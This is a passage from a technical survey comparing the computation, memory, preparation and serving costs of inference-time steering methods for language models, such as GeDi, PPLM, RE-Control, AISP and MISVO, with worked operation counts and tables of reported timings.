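*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids the backward passes by reweighting tokens. It uses a small language model trained to write differently depending on a code at the start of the text, such as "positive" or "negative". This model runs twice at each step, once with each code. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two forward passes are enough to score all the candidates, whereas FUDGE's predictor has to score 200 candidates separately.

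Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classifier. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and it is equally likely under both codes. If the next word is "lovely" with probability 0.6 under the positive code and 0.2 under the negative code, the text with "lovely" added is positive with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the probabilities for "cold" are 0.2 and 0.6, the text with "cold" added is positive with probability 0.25. GeDi raises these results to a power that sets the strength of the steering, multiplies the main model's probabilities by them, and rescales the products to sum to 1. With a power of 1, original probabilities of 0.7 for "cold" and 0.3 for "lovely" become 0.44 for "cold" and 0.56 for "lovely".

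On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, *GeDi* reports generation more than 30 times faster than PPLM at its default settings. The operation counts roughly agree. With a guide of 345 million weights, GeDi needs about 2.2 billion multiply-adds per token, while PPLM with a discriminator needs about 61.5 billion, or 28 times as many.

GeDi needs more preparation than PPLM, whose word lists need no training. But training a small guide model took less than a day on one GPU, and the same guide can steer larger models. A guide trained on four topics could steer toward new topics when given just a keyword.

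### Distilling PPLM into adapters

Slow decoding is tolerable when text can be generated ahead of time, but a chatbot has to reply quickly. Madotto and colleagues therefore used PPLM to generate replies with a chosen attribute, then trained small blocks called residual adapters on those replies so that DialoGPT could produce similar ones directly, which is faster.

An adapter sits after each layer of the frozen language model and changes the hidden state x to

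x + ReLU(LN(x) · E) · D

where LN rescales x to a standard range, E is a learned matrix that compresses it to fewer numbers, and D is a learned matrix that expands the result back to full length. Each attribute needs its own set of adapters, which adds less than 1.5% to the model's weights. Generation then takes one ordinary forward pass per token, with no gradient.

The researchers cut 100 conversations into 1,100 openings to use as prompts. They used 80% of these to train the adapters and the rest for testing. An independent classifier found the wanted attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies and 49.5% of PPLM's, averaged over six attributes. The adapters also had lower perplexity, 41.6 against 45.9, but their replies were less varied and sometimes repeated words, as in "so so bad". Human judges rated the adapters' replies as more consistent with the attribute, and their ratings of how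 human the replies sounded did not differ significantly between the two methods.

The adapters outperformed PPLM, the method that produced their training data. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the adapters on PPLM's best-of-ten replies and then applied the same selection to the adapters' own replies.

Madotto and colleagues report 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for the adapters on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. That is a ratio of about 1,200, while the count above would explain a ratio of only about 40. At 148.5 seconds per token, writing 880 replies of 20 tokens each would take 30 days for a single attribute, so this is unlikely to be PPLM's usual speed. Even at 40 times the adapters' time, PPLM would need about five seconds per token, which is far too slow for conversation.

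### What RE-Control's updates add

For each token, RE-Control runs one forward pass through the language model, then repeatedly updates the hidden state using gradients from a much smaller value network. For Vicuna-7B, the value network has about 34 million weights. Each update requires a forward pass through this network and a gradient back to its input, which together take about 68 million multiply-adds. Thirty updates take about 2 billion, or 29% of the 7 billion in Vicuna's own forward pass.

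In Kong and colleagues' HH-RLHF test on A100 GPUs, the total time for Vicuna rose 42%, from 0.60 to 0.85 hours. For Falcon-7B, the value network had two layers instead of three, and so about half the weights, but each token required 200 updates. Those updates take about 7 billion multiply-adds per token, which should roughly double the running time. The measured time almost tripled, from 0.67 to 1.93 hours.

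Part of the difference may be noise, since Falcon took less time with a fixed steering vector (0.56 hours) than with no steering, even though adding a vector can't reduce the computation. But noise of that size is too small to explain the gap for Falcon. The updates probably use the GPU inefficiently, because each is a short chain of small operations that must wait for the previous update.

The number of updates mattered more than the size of the network. Each of Vicuna's 30 updates added about 30 seconds to the whole run, and each of Falcon's 200 added about 23 seconds. By the same arithmetic, Pref-CTRL's 100 updates nearly double the work for a seven-billion-weight model. The updates should add proportionally less work as language models grow. For a model with 70 billion weights and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, a three-layer value network of the same width would have about 50 million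 weights, and 30 updates would add only 4% to the work.

Classifiers like K-Steering's need even less compute. K-Steering's has 1.1 million weights, so one step takes 2.2 million multiply-adds, less than a thousandth of the computation in the language models it steered.

### Why controlled decoding took days

The token-reweighting methods in the same test were far slower. ARGS took 47.4 hours with Vicuna, and controlled decoding took 32.1 hours with Vicuna and 48.1 with Falcon. Kong and colleagues describe controlled decoding as 20 times slower than RE-Control, but by these figures it was 38 times slower with Vicuna and 25 times slower with Falcon.

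They attribute the difference to scoring several candidate tokens with repeated passes through a whole reward model. This explanation fits ARGS, which used a seven-billion-parameter reward model, but controlled decoding used RE-Control's small value network. Its heavy computation is in the language model, which must process each of the ten candidates to produce the hidden state that the value network scores. The next step can reuse the chosen candidate's pass, so the method needs about ten forward passes per token.

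Ten times Vicuna's unsteered 0.60 hours accounts for only 6 of the 32 hours. The implementation probably explains most of the remaining gap. Kong and colleagues ran RE-Control in batches of 30 or 60 prompts but used the ARGS researchers' code for the other two methods. If that code handled one prompt at a time, it wasted most of the GPU's capacity. A GPU reads all of a model's weights from memory for every pass, whether the pass processes one token or hundreds, so large batches are much more efficient. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, Xu and colleagues measured 68 tokens per second for single prompts and 10,248 for batches. The code would also be slow if it reprocessed the whole text for each candidate instead of reusing the cache.

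The ten candidates share the same earlier text and don't depend on one another, so good software could process them in parallel, which isn't possible for RE-Control's updates. RE-Control was much faster than the particular controlled decoding code used in the test, but a well-optimized version of that code could come much closer to RE-Control's speed.

### Costs before the first token

RE-Control's speed during generation depends on work done in advance. For HH-RLHF, the model's answers to the training prompts produce up to about 20 million hidden states, which take up to 169 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* reports 349,000 prompts for SHP, whose hidden states would take up to 366 gigabytes.

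Kong and colleagues then trained the value network for 100 passes over the data. At three multiply-adds per weight for each training state, this takes up to 2 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, slightly more than the 1.4 × 10¹⁷ Vicuna needs to generate the answers. A new reward model requires new scores and a new value network, but the saved answers and states can be reused. A new language model requires starting again, because its hidden states encode information differently.

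Fine-tuning takes more compute at first but adds none per token once the trained matrices have been merged into the weights. The DPO run in the same study used about 160,000 pairs of responses, with at most 1,024 tokens in each sequence. Each token needs a forward and a backward pass through the trained model and a forward pass through the original, for a total of at most 7 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds. RE-Control's 30 updates add 2 billion multiply-adds per token, so fine-tuning would use less compute overall after at most about 3.5 billion tokens of output. A busy chatbot would soon generate that many, but a researcher trying out ten reward models on a few thousand prompts would use less compute with RE-Control.

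### Hundreds of drafts for one answer

AISP and MISVO need no value network, but they write 256 or 1,024 full responses to each prompt.

The random edits themselves add little time. For Llama-3-8B on an A100, *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* reports 7.75 seconds for a round of 32 AISP responses, each 128 tokens, and 7.68 seconds for 32 ordinary samples. However, AISP's 32 rounds have to run in sequence, which takes about four minutes per prompt at that rate. With enough hardware, best-of-N could instead generate all 1,024 responses at once.

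AISP can use the GPU more efficiently by processing several prompts together. With four prompts and eight responses to each per round, it took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32. Most of the extra time came from short prompts waiting for long ones in the same batch. Sorting the prompts by length reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

Memory also limits these methods. The AISP experiments had to cap prompts at 1,900 tokens for Vicuna on 80-gigabyte GPUs, and at 700 tokens on a 40-gigabyte one. Vicuna's keys and values take about half a megabyte per token, so 32 copies of a 1,900-token prompt occupy about 32 gigabytes before the model writes anything.

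Entesari and colleagues timed MISVO on an H200, a data-centre GPU, with 256 responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. These are averages over ten prompts:

| Method | Time, LFM2.5-1.2B | Peak memory | Time, Gemma-3-4B | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

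MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-N. Much of the extra time must come from its schedule, because best-of-N generated all 256 responses together, while MISVO and AISP generated theirs in 16 rounds of 16. For one 512-token answer from Gemma, MISVO's speed would be equivalent to three tokens per second.

MISVO's high memory use comes mainly from the size of the model's vocabulary. Its reward gradient needs the full next-token distribution at every position of every response in a round. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so one such array for 16 responses of 512 tokens takes 4.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Entesari and colleagues also attribute the memory use to the hidden states that MISVO keeps from the first round, but these take about a hundredth as much. MISVO used 26.6 gigabytes more memory than best-of-N on Gemma and 7.0 gigabytes more on LFM2.5, whose vocabulary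 is a quarter the size. Processing the arrays in smaller pieces might reduce the peak, though the researchers did not test this.

Building the Fisher matrix explicitly would take V · d² multiply-adds per token, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the hidden state. For Gemma, this is about 1.7 trillion, equivalent to more than 400 forward passes. MISVO instead uses two multiplications that take about V · d multiply-adds each.

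### Serving many users at once

Serving software such as vLLM combines many users' requests into one batch. In continuous batching, a new request joins as soon as another finishes. The software is built to generate the next token for every request in the batch with a single forward pass, and steering methods disrupt this to different degrees.

PPLM is the least suited to serving software. It needs backward passes, which this software usually omits, and it must keep every layer's intermediate results until the gradient is computed. Serving software can also store the keys and values of a shared opening, such as a company's standard instructions, once for many users. Because PPLM edits the cached keys and values, each user would need a private copy.

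RE-Control is easier to batch because it acts after the last layer. The software can stack all the requests' pre-logit states and compute their gradients together, since each value depends on only one state. But every request in the batch, including those that don't need steering, then waits for all 30 or 200 updates. A trigger like BRT-Align's saves time only if the software can separate the flagged requests from the rest.

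EasySteer, which Xu and colleagues built on vLLM, shows what simpler edits cost in such a system. A wrapper around each layer intercepts the hidden states and adds a fixed vector. The researchers tested it on a 1.5-billion-weight model with vectors of zeros, so that steering could not change the length of the text:

| Setting | Single prompt, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
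|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.8 tokens/s | 10,248 tokens/s | 7,563 tokens/s |
| One layer | 60.6 | 9,194 | 7,243 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering all the layers reduced speed in batches by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones, and by 21% for single prompts with short outputs. Adding a vector of 1,536 numbers at each of 28 layers takes only about 43,000 additions per token, compared with the model's 1.5 billion multiply-adds, so nearly all of the slowdown must come from interrupting the model's normal operation. Gradient-based edits require many more small operations per token, so they would probably also slow a serving system more than their operation counts suggest.

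The choice of software affected speed more than steering did. With long outputs generated in batches and all layers steered, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older steering libraries.

### Work, preparation and access

The table below counts passes through the language model for each token of the final answer. "Access" means what the method must be able to read or change in a running model.

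| Method | Passes per token of the answer | Preparation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector | 1 forward | Record hidden states on example prompts | Hidden states |
| PPLM, word list | 4 forward, 3 backward | Write the list | Cache, and gradients through the model |
| PPLM, discriminator | 21 forward, 20 backward | Train a one-layer classifier for each language model | Cache, and gradients through the model |
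| Adapters distilled from PPLM | 1 forward, slightly enlarged | Generate replies with PPLM and train adapters for each attribute | Ability to insert layers |
| K-Steering | 1 forward, plus one or more small classifier steps | Train a classifier on labelled hidden states | Hidden states at the steered layers |
| GeDi | 1 forward, plus 2 through a smaller model | Train the smaller model, in under a day on one GPU | Next-token probabilities and a shared vocabulary |
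| Controlled decoding, 10 candidates | About 10 forward | Same as RE-Control | Next-token probabilities and pre-logit states |
| RE-Control | 1 forward, plus 30 to 200 value-network updates | Generate and score responses, store hidden states and train a value network for each language model | Pre-logit state |
| Best-of-N | N forward, plus scoring | Obtain a reward model | Finished text |
| AISP | 1,024 forward, plus scoring | Obtain a reward model and tune three settings | Pre-logit state |
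| MISVO | 256 or 1,024 forward, plus scoring and output-matrix products | Obtain a reward model | Pre-logit state and output matrix |
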